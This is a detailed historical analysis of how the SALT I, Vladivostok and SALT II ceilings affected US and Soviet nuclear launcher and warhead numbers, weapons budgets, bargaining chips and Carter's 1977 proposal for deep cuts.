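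The American total of 1,046 MIRVed missiles exactly matches the sum of Moorer's March 1973 forecasts. Neither Vladivostok nor four more years of talks had changed that programme. The United States left 274 places under the ceiling unused, although it had 450 other Minuteman missiles it could have converted to carry MIRVs. This is some evidence against the view that governments build up to whatever ceiling they negotiate.

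The Soviet Union went from ten MIRVed missiles in 1974 to 704 in late 1978, an increase of about 175 a year. At that pace it would have had 1,950 by the end of 1985, the number American intelligence had thought most likely without an agreement. But the buildup slowed, and by Norris and Cochran's figures the Soviet Union had 1,118 at the end of 1985, with 818 on land and 300 on submarines. That was 202 below the Vladivostok ceiling.

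*Outlasting SALT II and Preparing for SALT III* (Hoehn 1979), a Rand Corporation report for the Air Force, predicted that the ceilings would start to restrain the Soviet Union in about 1983, once it had enough modern weapons to fill them. The Soviet Union never reached the limit of 1,320, so that limit explains poorly why it stopped where it did. SALT II added a separate limit of 820 on MIRVed ICBMs, and the Soviet Union stopped two short of it. But this force was also about the size that Soviet planners had chosen around 1970, when they aimed for 6,200 to 6,500 ICBM warheads. Norris and Cochran's figure for 1985 is 6,420. Kataev's breakdown of the force gives about 6,100, or 6,450 if each cluster of three warheads that could not be aimed separately counts as three.

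### Submarines at the limit

The Soviet figure of 950 submarine launchers equals the maximum in the 1972 protocol. To reach it, the Soviet Union had to give up old launchers. Norris and Cochran's tables show that it retired all 209 of its SS-7 and SS-8 missiles between 1975 and 1978.

The later figures suggest that the Soviet navy wanted more missile submarines than the limit allowed. It added about 80 to 120 launchers a year from 1970 to 1977, then the growth almost stopped. Adding up the submarine classes in Norris and Cochran's tables gives 62 modern missile submarines at the end of 1978, the most the protocol allowed, and 62 again at the end of 1985. In those seven years the navy brought in ten large new submarines and withdrew ten of the Y-class.

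The first Y-class boat entered service in about 1968, so the Soviet navy was withdrawing them after only ten to seventeen years. The United States kept all 41 of its missile submarines until 1980, though the first had gone to sea in 1960. If the Soviet navy had kept the ten Y-class boats, it would have had 72 modern submarines in 1985 and 160 more launchers than it did. It might have retired some of them anyway, but the withdrawals are the best evidence in the force counts that a SALT ceiling was binding, and that ceiling applied to the weapon Moscow had been most reluctant to include.

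The effect was smaller than the White House had claimed in 1972. Replacing old boats with new ones also increased the number of warheads. A Y-class submarine had 16 missiles, each able to attack one target. A Typhoon, the largest of the new submarines, had 20 missiles with up to ten warheads each, for a maximum of 200. Soviet submarine warheads rose from 1,730 in 1978 to 2,872 in 1985, while the number of launchers fell slightly.

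### Warheads and launchers, 1970–1985

The table below uses Norris and Cochran's year-end figures. For several years, their printed Soviet launcher totals do not match the sum of the ICBMs, SLBMs and bombers, so the table uses the sum. The Soviet totals are slightly higher than SALT's, probably because they include missiles on old diesel submarines.

| Year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
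|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2,100 | 5,239 | 1,835 | 2,216 |
| 1971 | 2,087 | 6,340 | 2,075 | 2,441 |
| 1972 | 2,167 | 7,873 | 2,207 | 2,573 |
| 1973 | 2,133 | 9,156 | 2,339 | 2,711 |
| 1974 | 2,106 | 9,587 | 2,423 | 2,795 |
| 1975 | 2,106 | 10,090 | 2,515 | 3,217 |
| 1976 | 2,092 | 10,682 | 2,545 | 3,477 |
| 1977 | 2,092 | 10,810 | 2,562 | 4,242 |
| 1978 | 2,086 | 11,031 | 2,557 | 5,516 |
| 1979 | 2,086 | 10,800 | 2,548 | 6,571 |
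| 1980 | 2,022 | 10,608 | 2,545 | 7,480 |
| 1981 | 1,966 | 10,688 | 2,593 | 8,296 |
| 1982 | 1,921 | 10,515 | 2,545 | 8,904 |
| 1983 | 1,905 | 10,802 | 2,543 | 9,300 |
| 1984 | 1,943 | 11,500 | 2,540 | 9,626 |
| 1985 | 1,965 | 11,974 | 2,538 | 10,012 |

The Soviet launcher total rose by more than a third between 1970 and 1975, as the Soviet Union finished its silos and kept building submarines, and then hardly changed for ten years.

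Other counts give different totals but show a similar trend. The Pentagon's unclassified figures rise from 5,700 American and 2,500 Soviet warheads in mid-1972 to 9,000 and 7,000 at the start of 1981. Norris and Cochran think the Pentagon left out many bombs, partly because the true number would have revealed too much about American war plans. Their 1997 edition hardly changes the Soviet totals, giving 2,327 for 1970 and 9,997 for 1985.

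The Soviet total in 1985, about 10,000, fell between Kissinger's forecasts of 8,000 or 9,000 with the Vladivostok agreement and 11,000 or more without it. He may have been counting differently, so a gap of a thousand either way doesn't prove much.

### How a silo came to hold more warheads

In 1969 a Minuteman silo held a missile with one warhead. The Air Force lifted that missile out and lowered in a Minuteman III, which had three. There was still one launcher, but it now had two more warheads. The Air Force did this in 550 silos, which added 1,100 warheads and raised the ICBM total from 1,044 to 2,144. (The United States had 1,054 ICBMs, but ten carried radio transmitters for sending launch orders instead of warheads.)

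The navy gained more by the same method. It replaced Polaris missiles, each of which could attack one target, with Poseidons, which could carry ten MIRVs. The 496 replacements each added nine warheads, for a total of 4,464. Together with the Minuteman IIIs, that makes 5,564 more warheads with no new launchers. This is an upper estimate, because Poseidons probably carried an average of nine warheads for part of the period.

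Bombers followed a similar pattern. Between 1969 and 1978 the number of US bombers fell from 399 to 376, but the number of weapons they carried rose from 3,286 to 3,767. The main addition was a short-range attack missile, and the bombers carried 1,140 of them by 1975. Neither SALT I nor the Vladivostok terms limited these missiles.

The Soviet Union needed bigger missiles to carry its MIRVs, and it fitted them into existing silos. The Interim Agreement let it increase a silo's dimensions by 10 to 15 per cent. Widening a silo by 15 per cent without deepening it adds 32 per cent to its volume. Gas also pushed some of the new missiles out of the silo before their engines fired, so the silo needed less empty space for exhaust and could hold a larger missile.

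The SS-18 went into the silos of the heavy SS-9, and the SS-17 and SS-19 replaced the lighter SS-11. The totals for 1985 are below.

| Missile | Silos | Warheads per missile | Total warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-17 | 150 | 4 | 600 |
| SS-18 | 308 | 10 | 3,080 |
| SS-19 | 360 | 6 | 2,160 |
| **Total** | **818** | | **5,840** |

The new missiles added about 5,000 warheads to the 818 that the same silos would have held with one warhead each. The true figure is slightly lower, because Kataev's table gives 30 of the SS-18s a single very large warhead, although SALT counted them all as MIRVed. Hoehn wrote that Americans had not anticipated how large a threat to U.S. silos the Soviet Union could build while complying with the letter of SALT I.

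Accuracy, which a launcher count does not measure, also improved. According to Podvig, the first Soviet MIRVed missiles had a typical miss distance of 650 to 700 metres, and the versions that entered service from 1979 had one of roughly 350 to 430 metres. Against a hardened silo, halving the miss distance has about the same effect as making the warhead eight times more powerful.

### Cruise missiles

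A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet that flies low to avoid radar. The American model was about six metres long and flew at 530 miles per hour, less than 200 feet above the ground. It corrected its course by comparing the terrain below with maps in its computer. In tests it flew more than 2,000 miles, and its designers expected it to land within 100 to 300 feet of the target, according to Huisken's *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (1980).

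SALT depended on counting things that a satellite could see, and cruise missiles were very poorly suited to this method. An outside observer could not reliably tell a cruise missile's range or warhead type from its appearance, its test flights or the ship or aircraft that carried it.

From January 1975 the two governments argued about what they had agreed at Vladivostok. The United States held that, of the missiles carried on bombers, only ballistic ones counted toward the 2,400 ceiling, so it could add cruise missiles freely. The Soviet Union held that each cruise missile with a range over 600 kilometres counted as one. Under the Soviet interpretation, the 1,160 long-range cruise missiles that American bombers carried by 1985 would have taken up almost half of the ceiling.

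SALT II settled the dispute by counting each bomber with cruise missiles once under the limit of 1,320, which also covered MIRVed missiles. At most 1,200 of these could be ballistic missiles, so the last 120 places were available only for bombers with cruise missiles. Huisken argued that this virtually guaranteed the Soviet Union would modernize its bombers and arm them with cruise missiles. After Vladivostok, Kissinger had predicted that Moscow would probably give up its bombers to comply with the 2,400 ceiling. By February 1979, American officials were reporting Soviet tests of an air-launched cruise missile to a range of about 750 miles.

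The same rule eventually restrained the United States. In September 1985 it deactivated a Poseidon submarine to stay within the limit, and at the end of that year it had 1,198 MIRVed missiles as well as its cruise-missile bombers. It stopped complying in November 1986, when it deployed its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* (1986) reported.

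### The Backfire and other weapons outside the count

The Backfire entered service in late 1974, around the time of the Vladivostok summit. The two governments disagreed over whether it was a heavy bomber. If it was, each one would count towards a ceiling that the Soviet Union already exceeded. The United States eventually conceded that it was not. Croker (2012) describes the aircraft as a military problem that became political and as a favourite argument of SALT II's opponents.

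Two days before signing SALT II, Brezhnev gave Carter a written statement about the Backfire and confirmed that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on that basis. At that rate, the Soviet Union could have built about 195 more by the end of 1985. That is about three-quarters of the number of launchers (254) it would have had to remove to meet the treaty's final ceiling of 2,250. But a Backfire was less useful than an ICBM for attacking the United States. Norris and Cochran left it out of their tables because they thought its role was in Europe and Asia.

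The SS-20 was also not counted, because its range of more than 3,000 miles was too short for an ICBM. Huisken describes it as a scaled-down version of the SS-16, the mobile ICBM that Moscow gave up in SALT II. The Soviet Union had about 140 SS-20 launchers by the end of 1979. The programme may have moved from a limited category to an unlimited one, but Moscow also built the SS-20 to replace about 600 older missiles aimed at Europe. With three warheads each, 200 SS-20s could cover the same number of targets.

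Another gap was that SALT limited launchers but not spare missiles, so either country could store the missiles it removed from its silos or build extra ones. Hoehn worried that the Soviet Union might find a way to fire its spares from improvised sites, and that American planners would not know how many to expect.

### What the dates can show

The growth in warheads fits Smith's warning that an agreement would push the arms race into whatever it left unrestricted, but it would also have occurred if both countries had just continued programmes they had started before the agreement. The programmes' dates help to distinguish between the two explanations.

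| Weapon | Work under way | Entered service |
|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | flight tests by 1969 | 1970 |
| Poseidon | warhead production in 1970 | 1971 |
| SS-18 | 1969 | 1974 |
| SS-17 and SS-19 | 1970 | 1975 |
| American long-range cruise missile | proposed June 1972 | early 1980s |
| Improved SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 | 1976 | from 1979 |

American warhead growth is hard to attribute to the freeze. The total rose by about 1,100 in 1971, 1,500 in 1972 and 1,300 in 1973, then by fewer than 600 in each of the next ten years. If the freeze had diverted effort into warheads, growth should have sped up after 1972. The freeze didn't cause the flat launcher total either, since the United States had stopped adding missiles in 1967.

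The Soviet warhead count grew faster after the agreement, with the largest increase, nearly 1,300 warheads, in 1978. But most of the growth came from missiles that designers had begun in 1969 and 1970. The main later change that added ICBM warheads was the improved SS-18, which carried ten warheads instead of eight. Across 308 missiles, this added 616 warheads, about an eighth of the roughly 5,000 that MIRVs added to the Soviet ICBM force.

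These dates show that the two countries turned to warheads before they signed the freeze, contrary to the simplest version of the criticism. The dates don't rule out displacement, since Moscow may have started work on better missiles because it expected a limit on launchers. The date when work on a missile begins is also weak evidence of how many its owner will eventually build.

The American cruise missile fits that version much better. The Pentagon proposed it within a month of the SALT I signing, with little of the debate that usually preceded a new strategic weapon. Huisken attributes the proposal mainly to Laird, who wanted to show Moscow that the United States would match its build-up, and to John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, who feared that Soviet air defences might become able to stop ballistic warheads. Neither reason had much to do with a shortage of permitted launchers.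 But Huisken also found signs of a third reason, which did stem from a gap in the agreement. The Soviet Union had refused to discuss its own naval cruise missiles in SALT I, and American officials concluded that it would keep refusing until the United States had similar weapons to trade.

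## Budgets and public testimony: whether the ceilings licensed new weapons

American officials used SALT to win money for new weapons, most openly in June 1972, when Laird said he could not support the Moscow agreements unless Congress paid for a new missile submarine. It is harder to show that the agreements led the United States to buy weapons it would not otherwise have bought.

A ceiling above existing forces could encourage a country to build weapons in three ways. Officials might treat the ceiling as a level they have to reach. They might promise new weapons to the armed forces and sceptical senators in return for their support for the agreement. Or they might fund a weapon so that they can trade it away, then keep it after the deal is done. The records contain examples of all three. The exchange of weapons for support is the best documented, although most of those weapons were in development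 before SALT I.

### Ford's "obligation to stay up to that ceiling"

Ford announced the Vladivostok numbers on 2 December 1974. According to the White House's *Press Conference No. 5 of the President of the United States* (1974), the first reporter said the pact let the nuclear build-up go ahead, and asked how many billions of dollars it would cost. Ford replied that the pact capped future build-ups and reduced part of the current one. Another reporter pointed out that American forces had not quite reached the ceiling and asked whether he meant to reach it. Ford said he would stay below it, as agreed, "but we do have an obligation to stay up to that ceiling". He said his next budget would keep strategic forces at that level or aim for it.

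The Vladivostok terms created no such obligation. Ford probably meant that the United States had to match the Soviet Union. He had already told the reporters that equality was the keystone of the agreement and required adequate military spending.

Ford had already made the point to the National Security Council that morning, saying that "we have to fight to keep our forces up to the agreed level", according to the minutes filed with Kissinger's talking points. Kissinger replied that Congress would be "buying perceived inferiority" if it refused. He also thought Moscow might hold up the final treaty if it concluded that the United States had no chance of reaching its levels.

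The next defence budget gives some idea of how much this argument affected spending. Schlesinger told the same meeting that he wanted $94.6 billion. The Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, wanted about $93 billion. Kissinger said the administration needed at least Schlesinger's figure. In February 1975 a German newspaper reported the request to Congress as $92.8 billion, according to the CIA's *Perceptions of the US-Soviet Strategic Balance* (1975), a survey of the foreign press. If these figures all measure the same kind of spending, as they seem to, the request was close to the budget office's figure, and Schlesinger did not get even an extra 2 per cent after the new ceiling was agreed. Ford could still have protected strategic weapons within the smaller total.

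Ford's forecast also fits poorly with an obligation to reach 2,400 launchers. He told the reporters that strategic forces cost roughly $18 billion a year and would continue to cost about that much, plus inflation, while the B-1 and the Trident entered service. Judging by Schlesinger's warning in October, a flat budget could cover the existing plan but probably not another 400 launchers.

The United States never reached the ceiling, even counting its stored bombers. Ford and Kissinger felt obliged to request forces at the permitted level, but Congress and the next president did not feel bound to buy them.

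A high ceiling might even slow a build-up. *SALT Two* (Sloss 1978), apparently written within months of Vladivostok, pointed out that the agreement gave Moscow equality in MIRVed missiles years before it could have built enough to match the United States. Sloss, a former State Department official, thought Soviet leaders might deploy land-based missiles more slowly because they already had the prestige of equal numbers. The Soviet Union did stop short of the MIRV limit, but its earlier plans may explain that just as well.

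The ABM Treaty, which allowed the United States a second missile-defence site, around Washington, is a better example of officials treating a limit as a target. The State Department transcript *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant* records an Oval Office meeting held a few days before Rogers testified to the Senate on 19 June 1972. Nixon recalled asking "who in the hell wants to build it". Kissinger called seeking the site a major mistake, and said the administration had relied on Laird's written guarantee that Congress would approve it.

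But Nixon had already told congressional leaders that he wanted the site, and that negotiating for it and then failing to build it would send the Russians the wrong signal. Rogers thought the site might have some psychological advantage even if it was a waste of money. The three men also found practical arguments for it, such as defending against a small attack by a third country and keeping American engineers in the field. Even so, they had been sceptical of the site and now supported it largely because the treaty permitted it, though the United States never built it.

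### What Laird wanted for supporting SALT I

On 6 June 1972, eleven days after the signing in Moscow, Laird told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress rejected funds for a new missile submarine and other offensive weapons. Rogers told Nixon that Laird's conditions covered the Trident, the B-1 and apparently the Washington ABM site.

The Joint Chiefs had similar conditions. Van Cleave (1972), a political scientist who had advised the American delegation, described them to the Senate Armed Services Committee that July in *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*. He said that Laird and the Chiefs considered the agreements acceptable only with a vigorous research programme, modernization of the permitted forces, funding for the B-1 and the Trident, and precautions in case the agreements broke down. The OSD Historical Office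 likewise found that the Chiefs' consent to the talks depended on continued research into new offensive weapons.

Nixon also wanted the weapons, but he didn't want to make them a condition of the agreements. He agreed with Rogers and Kissinger that the administration should support both the agreements and the weapons, but argue that they should "stand on their own feet". Rogers worried that Jackson might delay approval until he saw what happened to the defence budget. Nixon expected a fight with liberals such as J. William Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. He thought Laird had been too threatening, but added that Laird "was talking to his constituency". Officials therefore separated the weapons from the agreements partly for tactical reasons, and public testimony probably understates how closely they connected the two.

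Laird made the connection more gently in his own testimony. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited* (1979) quotes him telling senators that the United States would have an adequate deterrent when the freeze expired if Congress approved the programmes he had recommended. He named the Trident, the B-1 and Site Defense, a system for protecting missile silos. The table also includes the Washington site and the long-range cruise missile, which the Pentagon proposed that June.

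| Programme | Status when SALT I was signed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Trident submarine | in development, under the name ULMS | continued |
| B-1 bomber | in development since about 1966 | Carter cancelled production in June 1977 |
| Site Defense | in development | no longer viable by 1977 |
| Washington ABM site | early preparation | never built |
| Long-range cruise missile | not yet proposed | entered service in the early 1980s |

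Only two of the five programs clearly survived the decade. Only the cruise missile was new. The armed forces already wanted the others, so Laird was using the agreement to defend existing plans. His testimony is good evidence of the political bargain but weak evidence that SALT caused the programs.

The case for the Trident also included arguments that did not depend on SALT. The Congressional Record (1972) for 27 July covers a Senate debate on an amendment by Lloyd Bentsen of Texas, in which senators disagreed over whether to proceed with the submarine or delay it. John Pastore of Rhode Island, who supported the Trident, read a letter from Admiral Hyman Rickover, the creator of the nuclear navy. Rickover wrote that the oldest Polaris submarine would be nearly 20 years old before the first Trident was ready, and that the short range of Polaris missiles limited where the existing submarines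 could patrol.

A Nixon budget request from after SALT I included $1.3 billion for the Trident, $500 million for the B-1 and $125 million for cruise missiles, according to Time's *Arming to Disarm in the Age of Detente*. The total, about $1.9 billion, was roughly an eighth of the $15 billion a year that a reporter at Ford's press conference gave as the cost of strategic arms. The Air Force hoped to buy 244 B-1s for $11 billion, and each Trident submarine would eventually cost $1.3 billion, so the bombers and ten submarines would cost $24 billion.

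Carter's officials offered a similar exchange for SALT II. In April 1979 Harold Brown said that even with the treaty, the United States would need to expand its strategic programmes. He promised that the country could deploy the cruise missile, the Trident and a large new ICBM, the MX, on the planned schedule.

The Heritage Foundation objected that such promises were unreliable, because Congress could refuse the money or a new president could cancel the weapons, as Carter had cancelled the B-1. Arms control supporters worried instead that the weapons would be built. The record of the 1972 promises partly supports both concerns.

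### Bargaining chips after the bargain

Herbert Scoville, a former arms control official, thought that weapons meant as bargaining chips were usually kept rather than traded away. Scoville (1977) argued that bargaining value had become the most effective justification for a weapon, particularly one of doubtful military value. Negotiations also took so long that the controls fell behind new technology.

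The Christian Science Monitor's *The bargaining chip theory* went further. It argued that supporters had at some time described virtually every strategic programme of the SALT decade as a bargaining chip, and that every such weapon except the ABM had gone into service in quantity. The second claim is too sweeping for the 1970s, because Carter cancelled the B-1, though Ronald Reagan later revived it.

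The best budgetary evidence is from January 1971, when Laird's deputy, David Packard, issued spending guidance for fiscal year 1973. *Melvin Laird and the Foundation of the Post-Vietnam Military* (Hunt, 2015) reports that Packard cut the army by $1.1 billion from the previous year, the navy and Marine Corps by $200 million, and the air force by $1.6 billion. Because the SALT talks were under way, he exempted strategic programmes, along with intelligence and military assistance, so the whole $2.9 billion had to come from conventional forces.

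The Joint Chiefs objected and asked for permission to cut the protected programmes as well. The army secretary, Stanley Resor, warned that the army would have to lose three of its thirteen divisions or give up all major modernization. So the negotiations seem to have kept strategic spending above the level the military might have chosen. Hunt does not quote Packard calling these programmes bargaining chips, but it is hard to see why else the talks would have protected them.

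Packard acted 16 months before the two countries agreed on any offensive limits, so his decision cannot be blamed on a high ceiling. Negotiations over deep cuts would have given him at least as good a reason to protect the weapons.

The cruise missile is the clearest case of a bargaining chip that was kept. American officials had wanted it partly to trade for Soviet naval cruise missiles. When Carter cancelled the B-1, he proposed putting air-launched cruise missiles on existing bombers instead, as the Heritage Foundation's *Congress and the Manned Penetrating Bomber Debate* (1980) recounts. Trading the missile away would then have meant losing the B-1's replacement too. The Christian Science Monitor later reported plans to buy more than 8,500 long-range cruise missiles.

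The United States also kept some older weapons for the same reason, at much less expense, although the Pentagon wanted to retire them. Four years after Kissinger described the oldest ICBMs and B-52s to Ford as bargaining chips, the ICBMs were still in their silos and many B-52s were in storage. The second round of talks had lasted six years by then, but the two countries had not yet signed SALT II, so an official could still argue that the bargaining wasn't over.

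The ABM is the main example of a bargaining chip that the United States traded away. In the June 1972 conversation, Nixon said that Congress had approved the system by one vote and would not approve any more of it. He concluded that "we're not really giving anything away". The administration had so little hope of keeping the programme that it was easier to trade most of it away, and Nixon suspected that the Soviet side still worried it might expand. The cruise missile had stronger support by the time the two governments were arguing over whether to limit it.

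### What the critics of Vladivostok wanted

Sloss divided critics of the 1974 ceilings, who all thought the agreement inadequate, into three groups. Supporters of arms control wanted lower numbers and limits on the quality of weapons. Sceptics of détente feared that high limits would encourage a competition in which the Soviet Union's larger missiles would give it an advantage. Other analysts doubted that an agreement did much to restrain or encourage an arms race, and objected mainly to the administration's exaggerated claims and its haste.

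Sloss concluded that the agreement constrained American programmes "very little, if at all". He thought both countries had probably already decided to modernize their forces instead of enlarging them.

Aviation Week (1974), an aerospace industry magazine, took nearly the same view in a 9 December editorial, which said the agreement allowed both countries to do "pretty much what they already contemplated" in modernizing their forces. The same issue also ran a headline saying that the United States would press ahead with the MX.

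Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist who worked on arms control, wrote in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* (1975) that the agreement put no substantial controls on existing or planned weapons, and that neither side would feel the limits until it reached them. But he credited it with settling several old disputes, including those over forward-based systems and the British and French submarines, and so making it easier to negotiate real limits later. His judgement agrees with the American planning documents, which he had presumably not seen.

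Senator Jackson wanted equal limits at a lower level. In December 1974 he urged Congress to send the Vladivostok agreement back for renegotiation, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear treaty support sought*. Schlesinger thought that Jackson's staff was behind much of the criticism, and that Jackson had already got the equal totals he had always demanded. But Jackson's 1972 amendment had not specified a level, so he could consistently object to an equal ceiling he considered too high.

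Nitze and others were more concerned about throw-weight, or missile payload. In 1972 Nitze had told senators that the next round of talks should aim mainly to reduce the payload of land-based missiles, especially the largest ones. The Vladivostok terms did not limit payload, so the larger Soviet missiles kept their advantage.

The administration replied that the United States could build larger missiles too. In a December paper, Kissinger said that existing American silos could hold missiles with far greater throw-weight. Ford told the press conference that this flexibility was one of the agreement's benefits. When a reporter asked whether that was an arms race, he answered that it would be an attempt to achieve equality. This was a reasonable reply to Nitze, but it conceded the arms controllers' main complaint, because Ford was defending a limit by pointing to a large new missile that it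 would allow.

Foreign reactions were similarly mixed. The CIA survey covered West German, British, French and Japanese media from September 1974 to February 1975. European commentators thought the high MIRV ceiling would give the Soviet Union a short-term advantage and both countries a long-term incentive to improve their weapons. *Der Spiegel* expected a new arms race, limited in numbers but not in quality. The French writer Raymond Aron also expected the United States to step up its technological efforts, though he thought the agreement had more symbolic value than an open disagreement would have. The French commentator Michel Tatu called the agreement the long-awaited breakthrough.

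### Whether SALT legitimized the Soviet build-up

Some critics made a different charge, that the agreements gave American approval to forces the Soviet Union had already built or planned. Van Cleave made this argument to the Senate in 1972. He conceded that the administration could claim to be recognizing an existing Soviet lead and stopping it from growing. But he thought formal approval by Congress went well beyond recognition, because it wrote the lead into law and advertised it to other countries. He expected those countries to see the United States accepting a weaker position and to adjust their foreign policies.

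Van Cleave compared the limits with the forces of November 1969, when SALT began and each country had around 1,040 ICBM launchers. A freeze then would have left the United States somewhat ahead. By that standard, the Soviet Union overtook the United States during the talks, and both countries then approved the result by signing the agreement. In 1979 the Heritage Foundation argued that the Soviet Union had used SALT I to legitimize a build-up it had already started.

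Nixon told Rogers and Kissinger in private that the United States had nothing to bargain with in offensive weapons, since it had no new land-based missile programme and the Joint Chiefs opposed a crash programme to build submarines. He said the agreement therefore did not limit the United States "in any way that we would not have been limited" by Congress. He added that officials could not talk this way in testimony.

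The administration argued publicly that the Soviet lead would be much worse without an agreement. Van Cleave was unconvinced, because officials had predicted for years that Soviet construction would soon level off, but now predicted that without an agreement the Soviet Union would build 1,000 more ICBMs in five years and have more than 90 Y-class submarines. He also noted that the president had suggested the United States would spend another $15 billion a year without an agreement, and he could not see how the agreements reduced the threat by that much.

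Nixon's private remarks support Van Cleave on whether the agreement saved money. He told Rogers and Kissinger that it was "totally unrealistic" to expect a $20 billion increase in the defence budget to catch up with the Soviet Union. If Congress would not have paid for a build-up, the agreement could not have saved the cost of one. Ford also made the doubtful argument that an agreement saved money. He told reporters in 1974 that without the Vladivostok agreement he would have had to increase strategic spending substantially, but he privately doubted that Congress would pay for the increase.

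The legitimation argument is difficult to test because it concerns how other governments would see the two powers, and it could hold even if the agreement added no missiles. The West German leaders in the CIA survey were more worried about conventional forces and cuts in Western defence budgets than about Soviet launcher totals. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt said that Ford had explained the positive significance of the Vladivostok agreement to him. These reactions don't suggest the loss of confidence that Van Cleave had predicted, though allies tend to be polite in public, and German newspapers were gloomier.

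### What the ceilings cost, and what lower ones would have cost

Kissinger said at his press conference on 7 December 1974 that the limits did not require the United States to spend more than it had already planned. He also said that Moscow would accept lower limits only if the United States first built up its forces dramatically.

The first claim described the terms correctly, but it conflicted with Ford's remark five days earlier. If the United States was obliged to reach 2,400 launchers, it would have to spend more than it had planned, which would not be necessary if it could stop at about 2,000.

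Sloss calculated how many new launchers the ceiling could justify. The United States could build about 660 in ten years by adding about 250 to reach 2,400, replacing 200 obsolete bombers, and replacing 214 Polaris and Titan missiles. The Soviet Union could deploy more than 1,500 by replacing its ICBMs and completing its submarine force. He thought the United States might have to spend more than the Soviet Union to keep up, because it had to build up to the total while the Soviet Union could cut back. He also expected much more political opposition in the United States.

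The opposition was stronger than the pressure to build, at least until the end of the decade. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Carter's Defense Budget*, strategic forces took the largest share of Carter's defence cuts. Carter slowed the MX and proposed closing the Minuteman III production line. By Heritage's count, the Minuteman III was the only strategic weapon still in production in the West in fiscal year 1977. Congress made him keep the line open, so there was some political pressure to keep buying missiles, but the number of Minuteman IIIs in silos stayed at 550. These decisions broadly support Kissinger's claim that the ceiling would not force up spending.

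Kissinger put a dollar figure on his second claim. According to NZPA-Reuter, he said that if Congress sent the agreement back for renegotiation, it should also vote up to $10 billion for a new arms build-up to give Moscow a reason to accept lower limits. The full $10 billion was more than half of what Ford said the country spent on strategic forces in a year.

This argument was fair for launchers. Brezhnev had already rejected an equal ceiling of 2,200, and he had little reason to reconsider while the United States was planning a smaller force than his. Kissinger was also challenging Jackson to pay for a build-up that Kissinger did not expect Congress to fund. He had told the council that the United States would never get an agreement once the Russians saw what Congress was doing.

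The argument was much weaker for MIRVs. On 2 December, Kissinger gave Ford a talking point that blamed the high limit on Moscow, which had rejected stricter ones for over a year. But a background paper in the same file said that the United States could not have accepted a much lower limit either "without jeopardizing the Trident program". The navy could have made room for the ten planned Tridents by retiring 15 of its 31 Poseidon submarines, but it was still converting some of the 31 to carry Poseidon missiles.

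Laird had demanded the Trident, among other weapons, in return for supporting SALT I, and two years later the submarine helped to keep the next ceiling high. The United States would probably have built it without either agreement because the Polaris fleet was ageing. But once officials had promised it to supporters of a strong defence, they could not easily propose a MIRV limit too low to accommodate it.

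## Later treaties: whether high ceilings led to cuts

Defenders of the Vladivostok ceilings also argued that a high limit would make a lower one easier to negotiate. Kissinger said in December 1974 that talks on reductions were "certain to be much easier" once a ceiling existed than while both sides were building without one. He added that whether the ceiling was 2,400, 2,200 or 2,000 was not decisive, and that this would make it easier to lower. The two countries did not agree on deep cuts until 1991. In the meantime the Soviet launcher total hardly changed, and in 1977 Moscow cited the Vladivostok ceiling in refusing a lower one.

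### Carter's proposal of March 1977

Carter came to office in January 1977 wanting lower levels than Ford had accepted. He spoke of "wiping the slate clean" of Kissinger's packages, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its volume on SALT II. His government also adopted the critics' complaint about Vladivostok. On 21 March his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the two countries should begin real reductions instead of adapting the limits to the weapons they had or planned to have, according to Dobrynin's *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* (1977).

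A week later Vance took two proposals to Moscow. The modest one kept the limits of 2,400 launchers and 1,320 MIRVed missiles and postponed the disputes over cruise missiles and the Backfire. The other, which Carter preferred, set the limits in the table. The table compares these limits with the forces that the two governments counted in November 1978, except that the last two Soviet figures are for 1985, when those programmes were complete. The Soviet transcript, *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance* (1977), contains the text of both proposals.

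| | Proposed limit | American force | Soviet force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers | 1,800–2,000 | 2,284 | 2,504 |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,100–1,200 | 1,046 | 704 |
| MIRVed ICBMs | 550 | 550 | 818 |
| Modern heavy ICBMs | 150 | 0 | 308 |

The proposal for deep cuts would have required the Soviet Union to remove 504 to 704 launchers and the United States 284 to 484, many of them bombers already in storage. But one of its ceilings was fitted to the existing American force. The limit on MIRVed ICBMs, the weapons that worried Washington most, was exactly the number of Minuteman IIIs in American silos.

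In return, the United States offered to give up the planned MX missile, and both countries would have stopped developing new ICBMs and improving old ones. Vance told Dobrynin that the MIRV limit would affect the United States more than the Soviet Union. This was true of the planned U.S. force of 1,286, but the existing force was already below the limit. Dobrynin asked what the Soviet Union would get in exchange, and warned that neither proposal offered a real basis for agreement.

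On 28 March Gromyko asked Vance whether every new American government would throw out what the last one had agreed. He said Moscow was ready to discuss reductions as soon as the two countries had signed a treaty based on Vladivostok, which contained "bridges" to further agreements. Kissinger had made the same argument. But Gromyko said that substantial cuts would have to take account of American nuclear forces near Soviet territory and the weapons of America's NATO allies. Vance replied that the United States would then bring up Soviet medium-range missiles. The ceiling of 2,400 had let both governments put these disputes aside because each could keep nearly all the launchers it wanted, but a much lower ceiling would have reopened them.

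Another argument against waiting is Gromyko's point that a weapon becomes many times harder to limit once a country has developed and deployed it. He was calling for immediate limits on cruise missiles, but the point applies equally to MIRVs, which the Vladivostok terms let both countries keep deploying until 1985.

Brezhnev rejected the proposals on 30 March. Vance had expected objections to particular numbers, perhaps with a counter-offer, and was angry to get neither. According to Vance's memoirs, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *January–May 1977*, Brezhnev called the American position "unconstructive and one-sided". The same notes give Dobrynin's later verdict that Carter had let go of the bird in his hand while chasing the bird of his dreams. Back in Washington, Vance defended the attempt by saying that earlier proposals had only "put ceilings" (transcript of Carter and Vance,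 1977, *Secretary of State Vance's Meetings With Soviet Leaders*).

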